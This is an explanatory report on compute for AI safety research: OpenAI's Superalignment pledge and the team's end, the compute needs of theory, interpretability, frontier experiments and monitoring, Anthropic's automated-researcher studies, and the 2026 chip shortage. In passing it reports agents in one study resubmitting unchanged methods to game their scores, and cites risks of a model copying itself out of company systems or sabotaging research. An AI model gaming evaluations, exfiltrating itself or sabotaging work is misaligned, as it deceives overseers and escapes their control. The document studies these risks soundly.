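Growth and a slow schedule together fit the reported share. If OpenAI had meant 5% a year, the team would have been due 1.5% of the company's compute in May 2024, which is in the middle of the reported range. Executives could then have told Leike that his team was getting what the company had promised, but nothing in either account suggests that they did. Kahn's source said the team never learned what the schedule was, and Murati's reported answer would be odd if the company was keeping its promise.

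### OpenAI's restatement in 2024

On 22 July 2024, five United States senators wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). They first asked whether the company planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what the actual percentage was. The question was generously worded. It left out the pledge's words "secured to date", replaced superintelligence alignment with the much broader AI safety, and requested a percentage only if the answer was no.

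Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold its promise of 20% of its compute for safety-related research over multiple years, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. He wrote that OpenAI had always meant the commitment for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. In a post on X on 1 August, which NDTV (2024) reproduced, Altman also wrote that OpenAI had committed "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company", but he did not say how much it had used so far.

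OpenAI's original post supports part of this defence. Sutskever and Leike wrote that they expected many teams to contribute, so compute that another team used to study superintelligence alignment could fairly count towards the 20%. Fortune and The New Yorker reported only what the Superalignment team received. If other teams were doing a lot of alignment research, OpenAI's total for this research was higher than 1% to 2%, but no public evidence shows by how much.

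But the original post seems to contradict the claim that the pledge covered safety work in general. Sutskever and Leike wrote that the new team's work was in addition to OpenAI's existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to reduce misuse, bias and other risks. The pledge was for research on controlling systems that did not yet exist. Under the 2024 version, OpenAI could apparently count the testing and safeguards it needs before selling a model, much of which it would have done without any pledge.

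The original four-year deadline, July 2027, has not passed either, and OpenAI could still easily meet the pledge under the less demanding readings. If it had secured about 103,000 H100e by July 2023, which is Epoch AI's estimate for the end of that year, running a fifth of that (20,600 H100e) for one year would satisfy both the 5%-a-year reading and the one that puts most of the compute at the end. This would take about 1.2% of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025 and cost about $360 million at $2 per H100e-hour, comparable to what Altman says the company has spent on mathematics.

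OpenAI may still meet the literal terms of its pledge, and might already have done so. But this would not help the team, now gone, that needed the chips in 2023 and 2024.

### Why the team went short

OpenAI made the pledge during the 2023 chip shortage, when its executives already knew that chips were hard to get. The shortage made the pledge harder to keep, and it would also explain the old hardware, since the newest chips were in greatest demand. But a shortage doesn't determine which team gets less compute. Based on the growth figures above, OpenAI could have given alignment research a fifth of its 2023 compute in May 2024 and still had 94% of its total compute at that point for everything else.

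Leike blamed the company's priorities. Most of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 went to R&D, so the team probably competed for chips mainly with other researchers, many of them training the models that OpenAI would sell next, although Leike's complaint about "shiny products" suggests that the chips went to customers. The researchers' belief that OpenAI was saving its best hardware for profitable work is most plausible if "profitable work" includes this training. OpenAI denies the charge, and outsiders can't settle the matter without its allocation records.

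The team's position probably got worse in November 2023, when the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted to fire him and gave him the news. OpenAI's staff rebelled, Sutskever said he regretted his part in the firing, and Altman returned as chief executive. Sutskever lost his board seat and never came back to work, although he did not formally leave until May 2024. Kahn's sources said he was the only person on the team with enough influence inside the company to argue successfully for the team's compute.

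Five sources told Kahn that the team's trouble getting compute grew worse after this conflict. One disagreed with the others' account and said the problems had existed from the start. Both versions can be true, since managers could have refused requests all along and refused more of them once Sutskever had gone. If the team was already short of compute in the autumn of 2023, when its co-leader was the chief scientist and a board member, then the board conflict worsened the problem but did not create it. Murati's reported remark that the pledge was never realistic also suggests that the problem began before November.

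The pledge had no schedule, so managers could give the team a small budget in any quarter without clearly breaking the promise, because they could still make up the difference later. The team had to compete for compute every three months like everyone else, which a commitment is supposed to prevent. If OpenAI had promised a fixed number of GPU-hours per quarter, Leike could have pointed to the shortfall in the first budget.

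OpenAI also benefited from the pledge before it delivered any compute. Sutskever and Leike used the announcement to recruit, ending it with an invitation for machine learning experts to apply. Leike later told The New Yorker that the effort had been "a pretty effective retention tool". The pledge gave researchers who cared about the long-term dangers of AI a reason to join OpenAI or stay there, which is valuable to a company that competes hard for talent. Once they had joined, OpenAI had less to gain from providing the compute, at least until people began to leave.

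OpenAI's executives may have made the promise in good faith in July 2023 and changed their minds as demand for their products grew. Murati's remark suggests that at least one senior executive did not think the company could keep the promise, but the public knows of the remark only through The New Yorker's reporting, and she may have been speaking with hindsight.

### What the team left behind

The Superalignment team did publish research during its ten months. In December 2023 it released a paper on experiments in which a less powerful AI model controlled a more powerful one, according to Kahn. The weaker model stood in for humans, who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, so researchers could study the problem before any superintelligence exists. Kahn's source said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas but did not say what they were,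 so it is impossible to judge how much research was lost.

Sutskever and Leike left in the same week of May 2024. OpenAI then told the team's other members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. Goldman and Kahn noted a Bloomberg report that the team's work would become part of OpenAI's broader research. Some of the research may therefore have continued under other names and managers, but it no longer had its own team or a leader whose main job was to ask for its compute.

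Altman and Brockman thanked Leike in a joint post on X and set out a different approach to safety. They wanted rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop", with much more emphasis on the models OpenAI was then developing than on theoretical ways to make future ones safe. Researchers learn a lot from testing real systems, so this emphasis has a sound scientific basis. It also moves effort towards safety work that a company has to do anyway before a release.

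By the time Leike resigned, OpenAI had lost at least six other safety researchers from various teams. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) reported a wider exodus of staff who worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person across most tasks. An OpenAI spokesperson told the magazine that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". According to Tech Brew, when The New Yorker's reporters later asked to speak to OpenAI researchers working on existential safety, which means preventing human extinction or a comparable disaster, a company representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing".

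## How much compute safety research needs

Some kinds of safety research depend on compute far more than others. If a team lost half its compute, theoretical work might hardly be affected, but projects that retrain large models might have to stop. The table sorts the main kinds of safety work by what they use compute for.

| Kind of work | Main use of compute | What a cut takes away |
|---|---|---|
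| Theory | Small calculations and simulations | Little at first |
| Experiments on small open models | Training and testing models that fit on one or a few GPUs | Repeat runs and comparisons between models |
| Interpretability | Running a model many times and analysing its internal values | Work on larger models, or on more of each model |
| Training experiments on frontier models | Retraining a company's most capable models and testing the results | Often the whole experiment |
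| Monitoring | Running a second model to check what the first one does | Coverage, or the quality of the checks |
| Research by AI agents | Running the agents and the experiments they design | The number of ideas tried |

### From theory to frontier models

Theoretical safety research needs the least compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how an AI company might divide its compute among customers, capabilities research and safety research, and anyone can run the model in a web browser. Gan used Claude to check the algebra and write the simulation code, so even this work required some compute for inference. A compute shortage hurts theorists mainly later, when they want to test their ideas on real models.

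Small open models with a few billion parameters, the internal values that training adjusts, can fit on a single GPU. When GPU-hours run short, repeat runs, which help separate a real effect from luck, are the easiest thing to drop. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study of AI agents that do safety research, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) removed one part of their system at a time to see which parts mattered. The system's score fell from 23.3% to 17.1% without the forum where the agents shared results. But they ran each version only once, so they treat the finding as suggestive.

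Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings by running it on many inputs, recording the values in its layers and often training further tools to decode them. The compute they need grows with the size of the model and how much of it they want to explain, so a cut in compute pushes them towards smaller models and narrower questions. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks to more practical goals, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. The team gave scientific reasons for the change, including better test tasks and the field's mixed record, though the new goals may well also need less compute.

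Other experiments need a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) and enough chips to retrain it. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 look for ways to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. With the best one, the model scored 65% in an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

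Only Anthropic could have run this experiment, because no one else has the early version. A team that loses its chips can't do the same work on a smaller model, because the experiment was meant to test whether a weaker AI can improve a stronger one at the frontier.

### Monitoring competes with customers

Companies monitor a model in use by running a second model that checks its activity for signs of misuse or misbehaviour. The more activity there is, the more compute this takes. OpenAI monitors all its standard internal coding agents this way, according to the Future of Life Institute's index. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor.) The monitor is a frontier-class model set to its highest reasoning effort, and it processes each agent's full conversation history. The index doesn't give the cost, but running such a monitor on all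 this activity must take a lot of compute.

If a company also monitors its customers' use, the checks take up chips that could serve more customers. If checking an answer takes r times as much compute as producing it, a company with a fixed stock of chips can serve 1/(1 + r) as many requests as it could without checks. It loses about 9% of its capacity if r is 0.1, and half if the monitor uses as much compute as the model it checks (r = 1).

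A company that is short of chips can monitor conversations with a smaller model or check only a sample of them. Checking one conversation in ten uses 90% less compute but misses at least nine in ten of the incidents that happen only once. Sampling works well for estimating how often a common fault occurs but poorly for catching a single dangerous act in time to stop it.

### Anthropic's study of automated researchers

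A study by Chen and colleagues, published in August 2026, is the best public evidence of how much safety research AI agents can do with modest compute. Chen did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme, with Wen of UC Berkeley and Kirchner of Anthropic.

The researchers chose ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). For each failure they picked three to five public benchmarks and a small open model, usually with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up and submitted its code to a monitoring model for approval. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200, and a separate program scored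 the result. The agents saw each other's scores and built on the best methods.

The researchers measured what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed. They combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve on at least one benchmark scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

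The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. All ten also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the improvements held on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 human safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average.

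The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' score is also the best of about 150 attempts at each failure, so luck inflates it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest that humans choose the tests, agents search for promising methods and humans refine them. Their original title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later version drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which fits the evidence better.

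Running the agents cost more than running their experiments. The agents proposed 1,601 methods, which at half an hour each comes to about 800 H200-hours of training. For a single failure, 150 methods take 75 GPU-hours, or $225 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. Chen and colleagues estimate that each agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960. The total is about $1,200 per failure, not counting the literature review, the monitors or the scoring.

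An earlier study, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on the Superalignment team's problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents recovered 97% of the performance normally lost by using a weak supervisor, while humans recovered 23%. According to a secondary source, Jengar's *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (2026), the agents used $18,000 of compute over 800 hours of research, or about $22 an hour.

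### How a shortage of researchers becomes a demand for chips

Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. The same amount pays for 37 agents for an hour, so a team that can't hire enough people has a strong reason to ask for compute instead.

If a safety team of 25 people, the size of the Superalignment team when it closed, supervised 40 agents per person around the clock all year, the 1,000 agents would cost about $35 million at $4 an hour each. If the agents trained models as often as those in the August study did, they would also keep about 310 H200s busy, which would add roughly $8 million. The 25 people would cost $7.5 million, at $150 an hour for 2,000 hours each. Compute would cost nearly six times as much as staff, and a cut in chips would slow the team more than losing several of its members.

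A thousand agents would not be many for a large developer. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that Anthropic has roughly 30,000 doing research and engineering at any given time. These agents also create more activity to monitor. In the August study, one monitor checked the code before each run, another compared it with the written description, and a third checked for cheating afterwards. The third monitor found cheating in 2.4% of cases, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

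Chips can't replace researchers for every problem, however. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment research includes important tasks with no clear test of success. Agents doing these tasks could make systematic errors that neither humans nor other agents notice, which could make a company confident that an unsafe model is safe. If they are right, more chips would speed up the work whose results can be measured, but people who can judge the rest would still be scarce.

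### Is safety research too cheap to suffer?

If a useful experiment costs $1,200, a company should be able to pay for it even in a severe shortage. The August study supports this view, and *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) also reports that an agent reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks with little human help. Small experiments can produce methods that work on larger models, so a team could do most of its searching in small experiments and save its large runs for the best candidates.

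The deception method was developed on a model with 2 billion parameters and still worked on one with 9 billion, but even that larger model is far smaller than a frontier model. Chen and colleagues also got good results from running agents for a week on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, but they had already chosen which ten failures to look for.

Some failures may not appear in small models. Chen and colleagues warn that a fault can be too minor in a weaker model for anyone to build a test for it, and then become dangerous in a more capable successor. Similarly, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that a model inclined to copy itself out of the company's systems, or to sabotage research, could plausibly succeed only once it is good enough at hacking and at working alone for long periods. Researchers can train a small model to imitate such behaviour, but this doesn't show whether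 a frontier model would develop it by itself.

Longer runs also increase the amount of compute needed. Chen and colleagues expect that some harder failures will appear only when agents work for days, and that researchers will need many long runs to observe them reliably. If one run occupies a GPU for three days instead of half an hour, 150 runs take 10,800 GPU-hours instead of 75. A larger model may need many GPUs at once, which would raise the total further. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

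Monitoring is the clearest exception to the claim that safety work needs little compute. A company can run a small experiment once and apply the result to every later model, but a monitor uses compute every time it runs, so monitoring needs compute indefinitely, and more of it as use grows.

A compute shortage probably does little harm to theory and small-model research inside a large company, if managers approve the requests. It does more harm to frontier experiments and monitoring, and the growing use of agents means that even small-model research needs more compute. A team short of compute would also tend to study the failures it can measure quickly on small models, which may not be the most dangerous ones.

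In Gan's model, if AI development at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research early on lowers the chance to 51%. If the original chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers either result by at most about one more percentage point. But Gan assumes that more compute for safety research produces knowledge that reduces the danger, so the model can't show whether safety research needs the compute.

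### What companies reveal about their effort

Epoch AI's breakdowns of company spending do not show safety separately, so outsiders have counted publications instead.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a January 2026 blog post, covers 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. It used a language model, Gemini Flash 3, to estimate from each title how likely the work was to be about safety, and counted the work as safety research if the model rated that more likely than not. In the trends fitted for each company, Anthropic's safety share fell markedly over time, OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly.

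The method has serious weaknesses. A title can mislead, and the count gives a short post the same weight as a year of work. Anthropic and OpenAI choose which work to feature on their blogs, while Google DeepMind's index lists papers of all kinds, including science unrelated to chatbots. The count also leaves out Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, where much of its safety research appears. The author admits that Anthropic's decline may only mean that its product teams are publishing more.

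The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index counts only technical safety research relevant to extreme risks and leaves out capabilities research and the documents that companies release with new models. It builds on a list by Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
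| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The index lists no such research from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Anthropic's safety output nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, while the January count shows safety falling as a share of its publications. Both can be true if its other publications grew faster.

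The Future of Life Institute also asked companies how many technical staff work mainly on safety. Five companies returned the survey, but only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". None of the index's 37 indicators measures the share of compute that goes to safety.

At least one developer has published the share of its compute that goes to safety work. On 17 September 2026, Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a snapshot of its compute allocation. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI R&D compute from 13 to 20 July, and AI-driven R&D about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Scripps News instead reported that between 6% and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", and may have combined two separate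 figures into a range. EconoTimes' version is more credible because it gives the dates and says what the percentages are shares of.

Tom's Hardware reported that at least 66% of Anthropic's compute went to R&D and the company's own use of Claude. If the 6% figure is right, safety work used about 4% of all Anthropic's compute. This estimate assumes that July was like the first half of 2026 and that both sources define R&D in roughly the same way. It is higher than the 1–2% reported for OpenAI's Superalignment team, but the OpenAI figure covers one team in an earlier period, while Anthropic's covers safety work across the company.

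Based on Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025, four per cent comes to about 48,000 H100e. That many chips could in theory do all 800 hours of training in the August study in one minute, so Anthropic's safety work must include much larger jobs than experiments of this kind.

### Papers, staff and compute measure different things

The number of safety papers a company publishes is a poor measure of the share of its compute that goes to safety research. A theorist may write several papers using almost no compute, and a team running a monitoring system may use thousands of chips without publishing anything. Companies also keep much of their capabilities research secret, so safety looks like a larger part of their work than it is. OpenAI's count of safety papers in the Future of Life Institute's index rose from 2 in 2023 to 12 in 2024, the year OpenAI disbanded a safety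 team that had complained of too little compute. Some of those papers came from other teams or from work begun earlier, but an outsider who saw only the increase could not have known about the complaint.

Staff numbers have a similar problem. Z.ai reports at least ten technical safety staff and has no papers in the index, because its team works on the immediate safety of its products. The link between staff and compute depends on how much each person uses:

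safety's share of compute = safety's share of staff × (compute per safety researcher ÷ compute per average researcher)

A compute share of 6% could mean that 12% of researchers work on safety and use half the average amount of compute, or that 3% do and use twice the average. Agents further weaken the link between safety's share of compute and its share of researchers, because one person can now use as much compute as a large team once did.

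Even compute shares are hard to compare unless companies count the same things. Suppose a company spends 4% of its compute on safety research and 3% on monitoring customers' use. It can report 7% for safety, or report 4% and count monitoring as part of serving customers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log the GPU-hours of every job and publish totals by type, with monitoring as a separate category. They think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points of total compute, the error could exceed Anthropic's entire safety share.

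The share of compute a company now gives to safety also doesn't show how much safety research needs. In the LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) asks companies to promise a quarter of their compute to safety once models reach a certain level of capability. ptd chose 25% because nuclear plants often spend 20% to 30% of their capital costs on safety. A firmer estimate would add up the compute needed for each experiment and check that researchers want to run, but the frontier experiments and monitoring that probably need the most compute are also the hardest for outsiders to estimate.

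## How the market rations chips among outside buyers

University groups and small nonprofits that rent chips get them from either large cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon, or "neoclouds", smaller firms that buy accelerators to rent out. When these sellers ran short in 2026, they chose between customers based on much more than price.

### How sellers choose their customers

The simplest way to ration chips is to raise prices until enough buyers give up, which means a group on a fixed grant can rent fewer hours. But prices don't always rise fast enough to end a shortage. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) explains that sellers of on-demand capacity, which customers rent by the hour without a contract, seldom change their prices. If demand jumps, the chips sell out and later customers find none to rent.

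A seller can also set a minimum order. In April 2026 The Information reported that Microsoft and other cloud companies were diverting GPUs to their own teams and bigger customers. According to Wallstreetcn's summary of that story, *算力 “阶级森严”?* (2026), Microsoft had begun to require customers renting Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to take at least 1,000 for at least a year. Exame (2026) reported the same minimum that day, but may have taken it from the same story. At $3.70 per chip per hour, a price one startup paid that spring, such an order costs about $32 million, and a $100,000 grant would cover the first 27 hours. SemiAnalysis adds that some of the biggest neoclouds no longer rent out single servers, which typically hold eight GPUs.

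Sellers like long contracts because they guarantee income, which a neocloud can borrow against to buy more chips. MarketNews' *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*, a repost that is hard to trace to its source, reports that CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, raised its minimum term from one year to three. But researchers tend to need chips in bursts. A Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times describes a startup that needed 120 GPUs for a two-month training run in 2025 and couldn't find a suitable contract. A one-year contract would have left it paying for ten months it didn't need.

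Deposits are a further obstacle. According to the same article, cloud providers often ask for as much as 30% of a multiyear contract upfront, and sometimes want a guarantor who will pay if the customer can't. Renting one eight-GPU server from a neocloud for three years at $2.35 per GPU-hour would cost about $494,000. A 30% deposit would be about $148,000, which is more than an entire $100,000 grant. Some venture-capital firms now act as guarantors for their startups, but a research group would have to persuade its university or a donor to do so.

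Microsoft also ranks its customers by how much they spend, according to Wallstreetcn. About 1,000 of the largest get priority, the next tier have their own sales representatives, and small organisations deal with a reseller such as CDW. A small nonprofit would almost certainly be in the bottom tier. A research group might do better by renting through its university, which may spend enough on cloud services to rank higher.

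Finally, a seller can take back chips that a customer isn't using. Microsoft reportedly tracks how much its pay-as-you-go customers use their GPUs and may withdraw access after a few idle hours, even from startups using free credits. This frees chips for other customers, but it suits a business with steady traffic far better than a researcher who runs an experiment overnight and then studies the results for two days.

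### The shortage of 2023

Cloud companies had rationed GPUs before. In April 2023, less than five months after the launch of ChatGPT, IT Brew's *Major cloud providers can’t keep up with demand for AI hardware* (2023) reported that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle were limiting access. Some customers told The Information that they had to wait months to rent the hardware. Wallstreetcn later reported that cloud companies gave priority to their own teams and to core customers such as OpenAI.

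Small firms were competing for H100s with much larger buyers. VentureBeat's *Nvidia GPU shortage is top gossip of Silicon Valley* quotes a widely shared blog post whose author guessed that OpenAI might want 50,000, Meta perhaps 25,000, and the four big cloud providers about 30,000 each. Roman Chernin, co-founder of the neocloud Nebius, told a panel hosted by The Information that startups signed three- and four-year deals without knowing whether they would survive that long. Venture-capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz put together their own pools of GPUs for the companies they had backed.

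These reports are about businesses. University groups that rented from the same clouds presumably faced the same limits, without investors to find chips for them. But many academics worked on machines their universities already owned.

### Prices and priority in 2026

The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. The firm surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers every month and checks their answers against actual transactions. It also sells price data and helps AI companies find GPUs to rent, so it has an interest in an active market.

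The Wall Street Journal, again citing SemiAnalysis, reported in October 2026 that the price had risen 60% in a year. If it started at $1.70, it rose to about $2.72. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that another index, based on transactions at neoclouds, was at $2.74 in the middle of that month. The two figures are close, though they may cover contracts of different lengths.

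Both are still below the $3 or so that an H100 cost in 2023, so the price alone makes the 2026 shortage look milder than it was. When SemiAnalysis tried to find 64 H100s or H200s (a slightly newer model) early in the year, half the providers it asked had sold out. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

Rents also moved unpredictably. Data from Ornn, a platform for trading compute, show H100 rents falling to about 23% below their January level during the first quarter (*ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia*, 2026), while SemiAnalysis's contract price was rising. Ornn's H100 rate then rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September (정, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, 2026). A researcher who had budgeted at the August price would have got 18% fewer hours in September.

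The largest AI developers bought much of the supply before smaller customers could get it. SemiAnalysis reports that they dominate contracts of four to five years, which often cover clusters of 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's newest GPUs. In 2026 they also started competing for shorter contracts and renewed their rentals of older H100s and H200s. Small research groups depend heavily on older chips. Without those renewals, these chips would have returned to the market as the big developers moved to newer ones.

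Digital Today, which also draws on The Information's story, names Anthropic as one of the developers whose rising demand led cloud companies to limit smaller customers. The reports that explicitly say clouds favoured OpenAI are about 2023. OpenAI would surely be one of Microsoft's biggest customers in 2026 too, but the published accounts say that large spenders get priority and do not show that any cloud reserved chips specifically for OpenAI.

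Even well-funded startups struggled to rent chips. Krea, an image-generation company that has raised $83 million, had rented several hundred Blackwell chips for six months at $2.80 an hour. When it wanted more in the spring of 2026, some salespeople stopped answering its calls and others demanded a three-year contract, according to Wallstreetcn. Krea eventually signed for one year at $3.70, 32% more than before. Lightning AI, a GPU cloud provider, had about 40,000 GPUs online and pending orders for roughly 400,000. Some customers had probably placed the same order with several sellers, so real demand may have been much lower.

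Pressure on small buyers appeared to ease in November. SpaceX, which rents out chips and also uses them for its own AI models, cut the price of small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour per GPU to between $10 and $12, according to an account of a SemiAnalysis client note in TMTPost's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. Large customers such as Anthropic and Google already paid about the new price, so small ones had been paying at least a quarter more for the same chips. Analysts at New Street Research see the cut as narrowing that gap, not as a collapse in prices, according to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026).

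SpaceX was also looking for new tenants for about 50,000 H200s that Anthropic might give up. According to IT之家's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力* (2026), Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that Anthropic would very probably keep renting from it and wanted more. SpaceX offered the H200s at about $5 an hour, some 23% below the going rate that week. That was still more than the market rate in early September, less than three months before, which Ornn had put at $4.56.

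### What a $100,000 grant buys

A grant buys a number of GPU-hours equal to its amount divided by the hourly price. If the price goes from p₀ to p₁, the number of hours falls by 1 − p₀/p₁, so the 38% price rise between October 2025 and March 2026 cut the hours a fixed grant buys by 28%.

| H100 price | Per GPU-hour | GPU-hours for $100,000 | Change from October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70 | 58,800 | |
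| One-year contract, March 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 | 42,600 | −28% |
| One-year contract, October 2026, if 60% above $1.70 | $2.72 | 36,800 | −38% |
| Median advertised price, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $3.53 | 28,300 | −52% |

42,600 hours is still a lot for small experiments. Anthropic's automated researchers needed about 75 GPU-hours of training for each alignment failure they worked on, so the grant would cover the training for hundreds of such projects. The loss would matter much more to a group that wants to retrain larger models.

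A small buyer probably can't get the contract price. Spread over a year, 58,800 GPU-hours is 6.7 GPUs running continuously and 42,600 is 4.9, but a standard server has eight. Renting a server for a year cost about $119,000 at the October 2025 price and $165,000 at the March price, so the grant was too small even before prices rose. The group would have to rent part of a server or rent for a shorter time, and would probably pay closer to the advertised price. The 52% in the last row therefore includes both the increase over the year and the gap between a negotiated contract price and a listed price.

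### Memory chips and university hardware

Universities that bought their own machines in 2026 avoided the rental market but faced a shortage of memory chips. AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, which takes about three times as much silicon per gigabyte as the ordinary memory in a server or laptop, according to AI Productivity's *AI's Hunger for Memory Chips Is Forcing Scientists to Scale Back Research* (2026). Three companies make about 95% of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory, according to The Week's *RAMageddon is ravaging the tech industry*. As these companies moved production to the more profitable AI memory, ordinary memory became scarce and expensive.

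The memory shortage also reduced the supply of GPUs for rent. SemiAnalysis found that manufacturers raised AI server prices by far more than the added cost of memory, and that some cloud operators then delayed or dropped plans to install new servers.

In March 2026 *Nature* reported on how the shortage was affecting scientists. According to AI Productivity's summary, the team of Pravallika Sree Rayanoothala, a plant pathologist at Centurion University in eastern India, cut the number of crops in a disease-forecasting project. The team also splits its data into smaller pieces and models them separately to avoid paying for expensive cloud memory. Some African researchers travel to richer universities abroad for six months to run their analyses, though this may have more to do with a long-standing lack of equipment than with memory prices in 2026.

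On 2 February, the University of British Columbia's research computing service warned researchers about the shortage (UBC ARC, 2026). It had seen prices rise more than 50% since the start of December. At a 50% higher price, a grant buys a third less equipment. Delivery of the affected equipment, which had taken two or three weeks, now took as long as five months, and the service warned that these delays could cause researchers to miss deadlines in their grants.

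*Rising Memory Costs and Supply Delays*, a notice from IT at the university's Okanagan campus (UBCO), gives lower figures, with server and storage prices up 20% to 40% and shipping times of 12 to 26 weeks or more. The notice covers ordinary departmental purchases as well as research machines, which may explain the difference. According to the notice, many sellers now held a quoted price for only two weeks, so a department with slow internal approval could have to start again at a higher price.

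A large university can bargain over some of this, but a small nonprofit has little to bargain with. UBC ARC offered to combine purchases from different research groups, and the university had arranged for one supplier to treat it as a priority customer.

Figures from Hyperion Research, which tracks the market for scientific computing, suggest that research centres everywhere were paying more for each machine. In the first half of 2026, revenue from on-site systems for high-performance computing and AI in science rose 19.9%, to $16.48 billion, while the number of systems shipped rose only 4.4%, according to HeadTopics' *HPC Market Sees 19.9% Spending Rise as Dell Surpasses HPE* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register. Spending per system therefore rose about 15%, partly because the systems were larger. Hyperion's analysts had expected a wider gap between growth in revenue and growth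 in shipments, and suggested that some centres were saving money by buying chips one or two generations old.

The overall server market, which AI companies and big clouds dominate, grew much faster. Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026), of the market research firm IDC, put growth in the second quarter at 52.0% by revenue and 15.4% by units. Some research centres turned to renting instead, shortly before rental capacity also ran short. Joseph (2026), in *HPC/AI Market Update*, reports that cloud use in Hyperion's market grew 29.7% in 2025, about twice as fast as on-site servers.

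New memory factories take years to build. In July 2026, IDC's Ubrani and Bouchard (2026) did not expect the memory shortage to ease until early 2028. Many research grants awarded in 2025 will have ended by then.

### Does much of the capacity sit idle?

Some critics say that the world has enough GPUs and that the companies renting them waste most of the capacity. Their main evidence is Cast AI's *Kubernetes Optimization Report* (2026), which found that GPUs were busy only 5% of the time on average. The report covers about 23,000 clusters, or groups of linked machines, according to Knowles (2026) in *Cast AI report finds 5% GPU use in Kubernetes clusters*. The clusters ran on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds and used Kubernetes, a common system for managing software across many machines. In TechRadar's *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle*, a strategist at io.net uses the 5% figure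 to argue that large companies hoard chips while small teams around the world can't afford any.

Cast AI sells software that reduces this kind of waste, and io.net runs a network that rents out other people's spare GPUs, so both have a commercial interest in the problem. Cast AI measured the clusters directly, before their owners switched on its automated tools, which is better evidence than a survey. But companies that look for such software probably waste more than most.

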